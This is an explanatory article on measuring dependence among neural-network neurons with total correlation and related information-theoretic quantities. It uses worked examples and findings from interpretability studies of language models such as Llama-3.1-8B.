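# Measuring dependence among many neurons at once: total correlation and the limits of pairwise correlation

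## Neurons as random variables

Total correlation, a quantity from information theory, is a single number that measures how strongly a group of variables depend on one another. In the study of artificial neural networks, the variables are the outputs of neurons. Researchers usually compare neurons two at a time, most often by correlation, but even a complete list of pairwise comparisons may not accurately describe a group of ten or a thousand neurons. Stating this problem exactly requires some terms from probability theory.

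### From a network to a table

An artificial neural network takes in a list of numbers that encodes an image or a piece of text and passes it through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one position in a layer's output list. In the simplest design, the network computes a neuron's output by multiplying each number entering the layer by a weight, adding up the products and applying a fixed non-linear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. A neuron's activation on an input is the number it outputs for that input.

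Large language models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Their layers contain attention blocks, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on each position separately. A "neuron" in a language model usually means a unit inside an MLP. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 14,336 such neurons in each. *Supernodes and Halos* (Cherilyn and Safaai, 2026) describes how each neuron takes its input from the model's running state, a vector of 4,096 numbers, and produces one activation. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by this activation and adds the result to the running state.

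Results depend on where in the MLP one measures. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the activations with the MLP's output, where the outgoing weights have mixed the activations. They needed about a hundred times fewer units with the activations than with the output to explain how Llama-3.1-8B makes verbs agree with their subjects.

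Recording the activations of n neurons in a network on N inputs gives a table with N rows and n columns. Each row holds the responses of all n neurons to one input, which for a language model is usually one position in one text. Each column holds one neuron's responses to all N inputs. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) defines what a neuron represents as this column. Neuroscientists who record from many brain cells at once get the same kind of table, with a row for each moment of the recording.

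A trained network normally gives the same activations for the same input, so the randomness comes from the choice of input. If we draw a row at random, each column becomes a random variable, a quantity with a range of possible values and a probability for each. Every claim about dependence between neurons therefore applies to a particular set of inputs. Two neurons that rise and fall together on English prose may be unrelated on computer code. Other neuron statistics also depend on the data. When Cherilyn and Safaai selected the 1% of neurons in each layer that mattered most to the model's prediction error, the sets from different kinds of text overlapped by only about 6%.

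### Measuring dependence between two neurons

Suppose we record only whether each of two neurons, A and B, is on or off. Over ten inputs, both are on four times, both are off four times, A alone is on once and B alone is on once. We treat these ten inputs as the whole population, so there is no sampling error.

Two variables are independent when learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. Equivalently, the probability of any combination of values is the product of the separate probabilities. A is on for half the inputs and so is B, so independence would require both to be on for a quarter of them. The actual share is 0.4, and the neurons are dependent. With more than two variables there are two conditions to keep apart. Pairwise independence means that the product rule holds for every two variables taken by themselves. Mutual independence means that it holds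 for all of them together,

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2)\cdots P(x_n),$$

which is a stronger demand.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two variables follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two activations on input i, and the bars denote averages. The correlation r lies between −1 and 1 and reaches either end only when one variable is an exact straight-line function of the other. If on is 1 and off is 0, every deviation from the average is ½ or −½. The 8 inputs where the neurons agree each add ¼ to the numerator, and the 2 where they differ each subtract ¼, which gives 1.5. The denominator is 2.5, so r = 0.6.

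Entropy, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, made the foundation of information theory, is the average uncertainty of a variable:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Neuron A is on half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. A neuron that is on for one input in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because guessing "off" is usually right. Applying the same formula to combinations of values gives the joint entropy. For A and B, this is 1.72 bits, less than the 2 bits they would have if they were independent.

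The shortfall is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) - H(A,B) = 1 + 1 - 1.72 = 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Correlation has no such guarantee. Suppose one neuron's activation is X, the other's is Y = X², and X takes five values equally often:

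| Input | X | Y = X² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |

The average of X is 0 and the average of Y is 2, so the products of the deviations are −4, 1, 0, −1 and 4. They add up to zero, so r = 0. But X completely determines Y, so their mutual information is 1.52 bits, the whole entropy of Y. The covariance of X and X², $E[X^3] - E[X]\,E[X^2]$, is zero for any X whose distribution is symmetric about zero (provided the averages exist), because both terms are zero.

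Zero correlation does imply independence when both variables take only two values, or when the pair is jointly Gaussian, meaning that the two together follow the multivariate bell curve. In the Gaussian case, mutual information depends only on the correlation: $I = -\tfrac12\log_2(1-r^2)$, which is 0.32 bits at r = 0.6 and under 0.01 bits at r = 0.1. Real activations are often not Gaussian. For example, a neuron that outputs zero for every negative sum has a spike of exact zeros in its distribution, which no Gaussian has.

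Activations are continuous numbers, and for these the sum in the entropy formula becomes an integral over the probability density p:

$$h(X) = -\int p(x)\log_2 p(x)\,dx$$

This is differential entropy. Unlike discrete entropy, it can be negative, and it changes when a neuron's values are rescaled. A variable spread evenly between 0 and 8 has a differential entropy of 3 bits, while one spread evenly between 0 and ½ has a differential entropy of −1 bit. A single differential entropy therefore means little. Mutual information is unaffected by rescaling, because the joint entropy and the sum of the separate entropies shift by the same amount.

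In a fixed network, mutual information can also fail to reflect what the network has learned. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) examines the mutual information between a network's input and one of its layers when the neurons apply a strictly increasing function without added noise. For continuous inputs, this quantity is infinite. For discrete inputs, it equals the entropy of the input for all but exceptional settings of the weights, whatever the network has learned. Earlier work found seemingly informative changes in it only because researchers sorted activations into coarse bins. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, the estimates all rise to the input's entropy, about 8.3 nats, as the bins shrink.

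If no value repeats within any column of an activation table, one neuron's activation identifies the row, and the row fixes every other neuron's activation. If we treat the table's $N$ rows as the whole distribution, with each row equally likely, any two columns share $\log_2 N$ bits, even if the neurons are unrelated. To get a useful estimate, we have to treat the rows as a sample from a smoother distribution or group nearby values together, and the estimate depends on how we do this.

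### What interpretability wants from it

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes, and with thousands of neurons per layer, they need a way to sort them. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) groups neurons by the absolute value of their Pearson correlation, on the reasoning that two highly correlated neurons encode similar information and so are redundant.

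Pruning, the removal of neurons to make a network smaller, applies that reasoning. Suppose b = 2a + 1 on every input. Then $w_1 a + w_2 b = (w_1 + 2w_2)a + w_2$, so an engineer can delete b and adjust the next layer's weights and bias without changing what it computes. *Decorrelating neurons using persistence* (2023) states more generally that when two neurons have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, a smaller network without one of them represents the same function almost everywhere.

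The same algebra works for larger groups. Suppose a hundred neurons are mutually independent with equal variance, and one more neuron outputs their sum. An engineer can again delete the extra neuron by adding its outgoing weight to those of the other hundred. But its correlation with each of them is only 1/√100 = 0.1, and the hundred are uncorrelated with one another. Someone checking for redundancy one pair at a time would therefore keep the extra neuron at any ordinary threshold.

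That case is constructed, but there are signs in trained networks too that whether a neuron can be spared depends on which others remain. Cherilyn and Safaai studied neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that draw heavily on the outputs of the most important neurons one layer earlier. When they removed half of all MLP neurons, preferentially removing these did no extra harm. When they removed 70%, it roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 629 to 1,221. The intact model's perplexity is 6.2, so both pruned models were already severely degraded and the comparison is coarse. The correlation among these neurons was on average only 1.06 times that in a matched random set.

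Dependence causes the most trouble in ablation. Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on some other input, and measuring how the network's output changes. A large change suggests that the neuron matters, but a small change is harder to interpret because other parts of the network may have compensated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studies the same behaviour in single attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, and notes that it hides the importance of components that other methods identify as critical.

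In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". To isolate the six, they switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers, then tested all 64 on/off combinations of the six on 100 prompts. They measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when the model's next-token probabilities match the intact model's and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more.

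| Neurons removed from the group of six | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any single one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The layer-14 and layer-5 neurons | 0.65 |
| The layer-14, layer-5 and layer-12 neurons | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

A researcher who ablated these neurons one at a time in this setting would conclude that none of them mattered. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

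The example shows joint redundancy, but it does not show that pairwise measures miss it. Shilov and colleagues found their groups from pairwise counts, by recording how often two neurons both ranked among the most influential in their layers on the same prompt. Ablation also measures effects on the output, which a table of activations does not contain. Two neurons with identical activations can have quite different effects on later layers, so deleting one without adjusting the weights may seriously degrade the output.

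Measurements on an intact network might predict how it compensates for damage if the compensating mechanism is already active beforehand, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues. The researchers gave four language models true and false statements to judge, found the one or two neurons that carried about half of each verdict, and gradually shifted the signal in those neurons instead of deleting it. The contributions of 68 of 81 downstream units changed roughly linearly with the shift rather than switching on suddenly. Most of the 68 had been counteracting the main neurons, so weakening the signal also weakened their opposition. The evidence comes from a single task, and the researchers chose the units because their output weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity. Opposition of this kind also differs from ordinary redundancy, in which neurons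 duplicate each other's signals. Still, if compensation is a relation between neurons that exists before any damage, ordinary activations may contain some trace of it.

It is mathematically possible for a group of neurons to be strongly dependent even when every pair in it looks nearly independent. The neuron that sums a hundred others is an example. It is much less clear how often trained networks or brains contain such groups, and whether anyone can detect them with the amount of data they can practically collect.

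## Total correlation and its worked values

In the ten-input example, neurons A and B had 2 bits of entropy separately and 1.72 bits jointly, and the gap between the two figures was their mutual information. Total correlation, written T, applies the same subtraction to a group of any size:

$$T(X_1;\dots;X_n) = \sum_{i=1}^n H(X_i) - H(X_1,\dots,X_n)$$

With two neurons, the total correlation T is their mutual information. The joint entropy cannot exceed the sum of the separate entropies, so T is never negative. The joint entropy also cannot fall below the entropy of any single neuron, so T is at most the sum of all the separate entropies except the largest. A group reaches this maximum when one neuron's activation determines all the others.

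*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that T is also the expected saving from compressing the neurons' activations together instead of separately. In the long run, the best possible separate codes need the sum of the neurons' individual entropies per input, while a code designed for the whole row of activations needs only the joint entropy.

### Divergence from independence

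A second definition compares the actual joint distribution with the one the neurons would have if they were independent. The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions p and q is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose data come from p, but we encode them with a code designed for q. The code length for an outcome x is then $\log 1/q(x)$ instead of the ideal $\log 1/p(x)$, and D is the average excess length. It is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q generally changes its value, so D is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

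For T, p is the joint distribution and q is the product of the marginals, where a marginal is the distribution of one neuron taken by itself:

$$T = \sum_x p(x_1,\dots,x_n)\log\frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{p(x_1)\cdots p(x_n)}$$

Splitting the logarithm recovers the first definition, since the log of the numerator averages to minus the joint entropy and the log of each factor in the denominator contributes the entropy of one neuron. For A and B, the two states in which the neurons agree have probability 0.4 each, and the other two have 0.1 each, compared with 0.25 for every state if the neurons were independent. The sum is 0.8 log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 log₂(0.1/0.25) = 0.28 bits, as before. This form also shows that T is zero exactly when the neurons are mutually independent, which is a stronger condition than pairwise independence.

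According to Austin's *Measures of correlation and mixtures of product measures* (2018), Watanabe introduced total correlation in 1960, and later researchers rediscovered it several times under new names. One is multi-information, used in the title of Studený's *Asymptotic behaviour of empirical multiinformation* (1987). In *The multiinformation function as a tool for measuring stochastic dependence* (1998), Studeny and Vejnarova calculated the divergence above for every subset of a collection of variables. *Multivariate information measures* (Timme, Alford and colleagues, 2011) also lists the names "integration" and "spatial stochastic interaction".

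T is one of several measures of divergence from independence. Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025), in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, place it in a family of measures that cannot increase when each variable is processed separately. These measures differ in how much weight they give to rare but strong dependencies, and T is highly sensitive to them. Carrara and Vanslette (2019), in *The Design of Entropic Quantifiers of Correlations and Their Application To Sufficiency*, start from the principle that the amount of correlation should change only when a transformation of the distribution requires it. They derive T as the only measure that satisfies their criteria, so its uniqueness depends on accepting those criteria. Austin describes T as one of the two simplest members of a large family of non-negative measures, each of which is the gap in an inequality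 between entropies.

### Adding neurons one at a time

T is easy to build up from smaller groups. Put the neurons in any order, and write H(X | Y) for the uncertainty that remains in X once Y is known. The joint entropy is the entropy of the first neuron, plus what remains in the second given the first, plus what remains in the third given the first two, and so on. Subtracting this from the sum of the separate entropies gives the chain rule:

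$$T = \sum_{i=2}^n \big[H(X_i) - H(X_i \mid X_1,\dots,X_{i-1})\big] = \sum_{i=2}^n I(X_i;\,X_1,\dots,X_{i-1})$$

Each term is the mutual information between one neuron and all the neurons before it, taken together. Reordering the neurons changes the terms but not their sum. Since no term is negative, adding a neuron to a group never lowers T.

The same reasoning works for groups of neurons. *Estimating Total Correlation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2020) proves that the T of two groups combined, such as two layers, is the sum of the T within each group and the mutual information between them.

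T also limits how well the rest of the group can predict a single neuron. Let M be the largest mutual information between any one neuron and all the others. Austin proves that T lies between M and (n − 1)M. If T is large relative to n, there must therefore be at least one neuron about which the others carry substantial information. Austin also uses an inequality of Marton's to show that when T is small relative to n, the joint distribution is close to an independent one. For on/off neurons, changing a small fraction of the states would turn one distribution into the other.

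By the chain rule, the total correlation T is at least as large as the mutual information of any pair in the group. But the sum of the mutual information over all pairs can be larger or smaller than T.

### Copied bits and parity bits

Two example groups each contain three on/off neurons, and every neuron is on half the time. In the first group, all three neurons are copies of each other. In the second, the group's parity is fixed, meaning that the number of neurons that are on is always even, and the four states that satisfy this rule are equally likely.

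| | Three copies | Fixed parity |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states | 000, 111 | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
| Sum of separate entropies | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Joint entropy | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Total correlation | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Mutual information of each pair | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Sum over the three pairs | 3 bits | 0 bits |

In the group of three copies, the second neuron adds 1 bit to the total correlation T, and the third adds another. The mutual information of the pairs sums to 3 bits because the sum counts the same shared bit once for every pair. In the parity group, the second neuron adds nothing, because any two neurons take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often. The third adds 1 bit, because the first two determine it. Every pairwise correlation and mutual information in this group is zero, so someone who compared the neurons two at a time would conclude that they were unrelated.

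The gap between the two cases grows with the number of neurons. The *Total Correlation* documentation for dit, a software library for discrete information theory, gives n − 1 bits for n identical bits and 1 bit for n bits of fixed parity, whatever n is. In a parity group, any n − 1 neurons are mutually independent, so leaving one out of the measurement reduces T to zero.

Parity is an extreme case. Timme and colleagues also work through the AND function, in which a third neuron is on only when two independent fair neurons are both on. T is 0.81 bits for this function. The third neuron shares 0.31 bits of information with each of the others, so the mutual information across pairs sums to 0.62 bits, and a pairwise comparison would therefore detect the dependence.

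Groups with different dependence structures can also have the same T. If two neurons carry the same fair bit and a third never changes, T is 1 bit, as it is for the three-neuron parity group. T measures how much dependence a group has, but not which neurons it involves or whether it is redundancy.

### Gaussian activations

For continuous activations, T uses differential entropies instead of discrete ones, and the effects of rescaling cancel, as they do in mutual information. Austin also gives a definition that works for any kind of variable, including one that has a spike at exactly zero and is otherwise continuous. This definition takes T to be the least upper bound of the values obtained by sorting each neuron's activations into finitely many bins and calculating T for the binned activations, over all choices of bins. Splitting the bins further never lowers the binned value of T.

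If the activations are jointly Gaussian, T has a closed formula. The differential entropy of n Gaussian variables with covariance matrix Σ is $\tfrac12\ln\big((2\pi e)^n\det\Sigma\big)$, and that of one variable with variance $\sigma_i^2$ is $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,\sigma_i^2)$. The determinant of Σ equals the product of all the variances times the determinant of the correlation matrix C. In the subtraction, everything except the last factor cancels, and the result, which Bi and colleagues also state, is

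$$T = -\tfrac12\ln\det C \ \text{ nats}$$

For two neurons, det C = 1 − r², so the formula for total correlation reduces to the one for mutual information. The determinant is 1 when all the neurons are uncorrelated and 0 when one is an exact linear combination of the others.

When the dependence is weak, a simpler expression comes close. The determinant of C is the product of its eigenvalues, which sum to n. If we write each eigenvalue as 1 + ε and use ln(1 + ε) ≈ ε − ε²/2, the terms in ε add up to zero, leaving a quarter of the sum of the ε². That sum equals the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of C, so

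$$T \approx \tfrac14\sum_{i\neq j} r_{ij}^2$$

Each pair appears twice in the sum and so contributes r²/2, and T is approximately the total of these contributions. The approximation requires every eigenvalue of C to be close to 1, which is a stricter condition than the correlations being small.

The neuron that sums a hundred others breaks this condition. If it also has a little independent noise, so that the hundred explain 99% of its variance, its correlation with each is 0.0995 and the approximation gives 0.50 nats. But the determinant is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the true value for Gaussian activations is 2.30 nats. As the noise approaches zero, T grows without limit while the approximation stays near 0.50.

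The approximation can also overestimate total correlation. Suppose that 14,336 Gaussian neurons, as many as in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, have a correlation of 0.01 between every pair. The approximation gives about 5,138 nats, but the exact value is about 70. Nearly all of this dependence comes from one weak signal that every neuron shares, and summing over pairs counts that signal repeatedly.

Real activations need not follow the Gaussian formula. If each neuron's own distribution is Gaussian, the formula gives a lower bound on T, because a Gaussian has the highest joint entropy of any distribution with the same covariance matrix. Otherwise, T can be higher or lower than the formula's value. The on/off neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.6 and share 0.28 bits, slightly less than the 0.32 bits the formula gives for that correlation. The earlier pair X and X² shares 1.52 bits, but its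 correlation is zero, so the formula gives 0 bits.

### Rescaling, rotation and the choice of inputs

T stays the same under any invertible change to a single neuron. For discrete values, such a change only relabels the states. For continuous values, a smooth invertible function f adds the average of ln |f′(X)| to both that neuron's entropy and the joint entropy, so the two additions cancel in T. A layer therefore has the same T before and after each neuron applies a strictly increasing function, such as the S-shaped tanh or sigmoid. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero, is not invertible. Austin proves that T never rises when each variable is replaced by a function of itself, so applying a ReLU either lowers T or leaves it unchanged.

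Mixing neurons together, by contrast, can change T. Take two Gaussian neurons a and b with variance 1 and correlation 0.6, for which T is 0.32 bits. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives two new variables, (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, with variances of 1.6 and 0.4. These are uncorrelated and jointly Gaussian, so T is now zero. The rotation loses no information, because it can be reversed. T falls because the rotation reduces the sum of the separate entropies while leaving the joint entropy unchanged. *Information Theory Measures via Multidimensional Gaussianization* (Laparra, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) gives a general formula for the change in T under a smooth map, which combines the changes in these two quantities.

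Rotation can also create dependence. Suppose two independent variables are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so their joint distribution fills a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees puts it on one corner. The new variables are still uncorrelated, but when one is near either extreme, the other must be near zero. Their T is 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31 nats, or 0.44 bits.

The value of T therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. Carrara and Vanslette call the division into variables a "split" and note that redefining it changes the question, because the correlations are then between different things. A researcher who first converts activations to principal components, the rotated coordinates in which all correlations are zero, removes all the linear dependence before calculating T. Measuring dependence between neurons requires calculating T on the neurons themselves.

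The choice of inputs can matter just as much. Suppose that each of a hundred on/off neurons is on for 90% of inputs from English prose and 10% of inputs from computer code, and that the neurons are mutually independent within each kind of text. T is zero on prose alone and on code alone. In an equal mix of the two, each neuron is on half the time, so the separate entropies sum to 100 bits. The joint entropy is only about 47.9 bits: 46.9 for the variation within each kind of text and 1 for the kind of text, which can be inferred almost perfectly from the hundred neurons. T is therefore about 52 bits, all of it due to the mixture. If the researcher knows the source of each input, averaging T within the sources gives zero again, an example of what Austin calls conditional total correlation.

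### Infinite values in deterministic layers

A network normally computes its activations without randomness, so the total correlation T can be infinite in a layer that has more neurons than its input has dimensions.

The simplest case has one continuous input X and two linear neurons that output X and 2X. Each pair of outputs falls on a single straight line in the plane. If the neurons were independent, the pair would fall on that line with probability zero. A KL divergence is infinite when the first distribution gives positive probability to a set that has zero probability under the second, so T is infinite. Binning gives the same result. If we divide the range of X into m equally likely intervals and the range of 2X to match, each neuron's interval determines the other's. The neurons then share ln m nats, which grows without limit as m increases. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic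 Learning* (2019) uses a similar partition for the mutual information between a network's input and its output.

The argument holds in any number of dimensions. Suppose the input has a probability density in d dimensions and feeds n linear neurons, none of them constant. If n is greater than d, the outputs lie in a flat slice of at most d dimensions, which has zero volume in the n-dimensional space of activations. The product of the marginals gives that slice zero probability, so T is infinite whatever the weights are. In the Gaussian case, the correlation matrix has determinant zero. T can be finite when n is at most d.

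Strictly increasing activation functions leave T infinite, because T is invariant under them. The mutual information between a continuous input and such a layer is also infinite, and *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) warns against estimating it from data, because the estimators are valid only if the true value is finite. The same warning applies to T, because a program may well return a finite number even when T is infinite.

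With ReLU neurons, T depends on how many are active together. Let X again be a single continuous input, symmetric about zero, and let two neurons output max(X, 0) and max(−X, 0). When one is active, the other is at zero, and the active neuron's exact value gives no further information about the other, so T is exactly 1 bit. If the second neuron instead outputs max(X + 1, 0), both are active whenever X is positive. On those inputs the outputs again fall on a line, so T is infinite.

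In general, T is infinite if more than d ReLU neurons are active together with positive probability. Their joint values then lie in a set of at most d dimensions, while independent neurons with the same marginals would spread over more dimensions. If no more than d are ever active together, T may be finite, but two active copies of the same neuron are enough to make it infinite. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) makes the related point that, for any given ReLU network, infinitely many continuous input distributions give a finite value for the information a layer carries about its input once the correct label is known.

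These results assume continuous inputs. A text is a sequence of tokens from a finite list, so for texts of limited length the true T of a language model's layer is finite. It is still uninformative if different inputs always produce different activations in every neuron. Each neuron then has the same entropy as the input, and so does the whole layer, so T is n − 1 times the entropy of the input, regardless of the weights. The mutual information between a discrete input and a layer usually doesn't depend on the weights either. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) attributes both the constant and the infinite values of mutual information to a deterministic network's ability to encode its input in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations.

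The same happens in an activation table with N equally likely rows and no repeated values in any column. Each column has an entropy of ln N, as does the whole table, so

$$T = n\ln N - \ln N = (n-1)\ln N$$

For 14,336 neurons and 10,000 inputs, this is about 132,000 nats. An untrained network or a table of random numbers would give the same result. So would shuffling each column of the original table separately, which destroys any real relation between the neurons. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) observes that mutual information likewise does not change when the patterns in a finite set of inputs are randomly permuted.

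Exact zeros from ReLU neurons lower the computed T but don't make it useful. If a neuron is at zero on a fraction q of the inputs and never repeats a nonzero value, its entropy is −q ln q + (1 − q) ln N. As long as no two rows are identical, T depends only on N and on how often each neuron is silent, not on which neurons are active together.

### Noise and bins set the scale

To get a meaningful value, a researcher has to decide how small a difference between two activations should count. One way is to add random noise to each neuron. Suppose two neurons both carry a Gaussian signal with variance 1, and each receives its own independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Their correlation is 1/(1 + σ²), and the Gaussian formula gives these values:

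| Noise σ | Correlation | T (nats) | T (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.9901 | 1.96 | 2.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 4.26 | 6.14 |
| 0.001 | 0.999999 | 6.56 | 9.47 |

Once the noise is small, each tenfold reduction adds ln 10 = 2.30 nats. The neurons are the same in every row, so the differences come only from the choice of σ.

This choice matters more in a larger layer. If n linear neurons receive a d-dimensional input and their weights span all d dimensions, the noise-free activations don't vary in n − d directions. Noise supplies all the variance in those directions, so T grows as (n − d) ln(1/σ). Its rate of growth in ln(1/σ) therefore gives the number of surplus neurons, n − d. In a linear layer with the dimensions of a Llama-3.1-8B MLP, 4,096 inputs and 14,336 neurons, T would increase by about 23,600 nats each time σ became ten times smaller.

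The noise has to be independent for each neuron. If it enters only at the layer's input, the neurons are still exact functions of the same d numbers, and T is still infinite. With noise of a fixed size, T is also no longer invariant to rescaling. In the example with σ = 0.1, doubling both signals has the same effect as halving the noise and raises T from 1.96 to 2.65 nats. Standardising every neuron to variance 1 beforehand avoids this, but gives a neuron that barely varies the same weight as one that varies a lot.

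There is no agreed way to choose the noise. In *A Stable Neural Statistical Dependence Estimator for Autoencoder Feature Analysis*, Hu and Príncipe (2026) studied autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a few features and then reconstruct it. They used a different measure of dependence from Shannon's, but their estimates of the dependence between the input and the noise-free features also grew without bound. Adding Gaussian noise to the features stabilized the estimates. They mostly used a noise variance of 10⁻⁴, and found that about 10⁻⁵ was the smallest variance that left the reconstructions unaffected. They also suggest that the variance intrinsic to an ordinary autoencoder could be around 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁹. In the two-neuron example, lowering the variance from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ would add 4.6 nats.

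A finite value can still provide little information about the network. *The problem of infinite information flow* (2025) considers a number between 0 and 1 that passes through a deterministic function. Uniform noise of width ε is then added, and values that leave the interval wrap round to the other end. One function shifts every number by a constant, so each output comes from a single input. Another multiplies by a whole number d and keeps the fractional part, so d different inputs lead to each output. For evenly distributed inputs, the mutual information between the input and the noisy output is ln(1/ε) with either function, so it depends only on the noise width.

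Binning raises the same issue. If two exact copies of a continuous neuron are sorted into k equally full bins, their T is ln k, which is 2.30 nats with 10 bins and 4.61 with 100. Each neuron's entropy is at most ln k, so T for a group of n neurons is at most (n − 1) ln k. Equally full bins give the same result after any strictly increasing transformation of a neuron's values, whereas the result from equal-width bins depends on how those values are spaced. With either method, the number of possible joint states rises steeply with the size of the group. Ten neurons with ten bins each have ten billion joint states, far more than the number of rows in an ordinary table. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) notes that binning approaches the true information as the bins shrink but suffers from this "curse of dimensionality". When the bins are fine enough, the rows all fall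 into separate bins and the calculation again gives (n − 1) ln N.

Fixing the scale in advance makes values comparable, but the chosen scale can determine which of two groups looks more dependent. Suppose one group of four Gaussian neurons, all with variance 1, has two exact copies and two independent neurons, while another has two independent pairs with a correlation of 0.95 within each pair. Adding independent noise with σ = 0.1 to every neuron gives a T of 1.96 nats for the first group and 2.16 for the second. With σ = 0.01, the order reverses, with 4.26 for the first and 2.33 for the second. Anyone who ranks groups of neurons by T should therefore check the ranking at several noise levels.

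## Redundancy, synergy and the order of a dependence

A large total correlation does not by itself show that neurons duplicate one another. Suppose two independent neurons each take one of 1,024 equally likely values, and a third neuron outputs their sum modulo 1,024. T is 10 bits, compared with 2 bits for three neurons that all carry the same fair bit. But no two of these neurons share any information, so none duplicates another. *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2019) treats sums of this kind as the extreme case of synergy, which is information available only from several neurons taken together. *Higher-Order Interactions and their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence Beyond Shannon-Information* (Jansma, 2023) calls it an open problem to measure how much of the dependence in a group is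 synergy and how much already exists in smaller subsets.

### Dual total correlation and O-information

According to *Hyperharmonic analysis for the study of high-order information-theoretic signals* (2020), Han introduced the dual total correlation in 1978. Like T, it is never negative, and it equals the mutual information when there are only two neurons. It starts from the joint entropy and subtracts the part that belongs to single neurons:

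$$B = H(X_1,\dots,X_n) - \sum_{i=1}^n H(X_i \mid X_{-i})$$

Here $X_{-i}$ stands for all the neurons except neuron i, so each subtracted term is the uncertainty left in one neuron once all the others are known. B is the remaining randomness, which two or more neurons share. In the copied and parity groups, the other neurons determine each one, so the subtracted terms are zero. B therefore equals the joint entropy, which is 1 bit for three identical bits and 2 bits for three bits with fixed parity.

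The O-information, which Rosas and colleagues defined, is the difference between the two measures:

$$\Omega = T - B$$

Ω = T − B is 2 − 1 = +1 bit for the identical bits and 1 − 2 = −1 bit for the parity group. Rosas and colleagues interpret T as the strength of the constraints on the group and B as the amount of randomness its members share. If n neurons are copies of one fair bit, they obey n − 1 constraints and share one bit. If their only constraint is fixed parity, they share n − 1 bits. Ω is therefore n − 2 for the copies and 2 − n for the parity group. These are the largest and smallest values possible for n on/off neurons, and no other groups reach them. A group is redundancy-dominated if Ω is positive and synergy-dominated if it is negative.

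Ω can also be calculated from total correlations alone, using a formula that Caprioglio, Mediano and Berthouze (2025), in *Synergistic Motifs in Gaussian Systems*, apply to Gaussian variables:

$$\Omega = \sum_{i=1}^n T(X_{-i}) - (n-2)\,T(X)$$

With three neurons, leaving one out leaves a pair, so Ω is the sum of the three pairwise mutual informations minus T. Ω is positive when this sum counts some of the dependence more than once, and negative when the sum is less than T. For the AND function, the sum is 0.62 bits and T is 0.81 bits, so Ω is −0.19 bits.

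The O-information (Ω) of any two neurons is zero, and the values for independent groups add up, so Ω can fail to reveal ordinary duplicates. Suppose that, out of ten on/off neurons, two are exact copies of each other, five have fixed parity and three are independent of everything else. The copies contribute nothing and the parity group contributes −3 bits, so Ω is −3 bits even though one of the copies could be removed without losing information. Rosas and colleagues show that Ω restricts the mutual information of individual pairs only when Ω is within 1 bit of its extreme values, which here are +8 and −8 bits.

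An O-information of zero is also ambiguous. The group may consist of separate dependent pairs, or redundancy and synergy may cancel, even within the same neurons. Suppose each of three neurons carries two bits. The first bit is identical in all three, and the second bits form a parity group. T and B are then both 3 bits, so Ω is zero.

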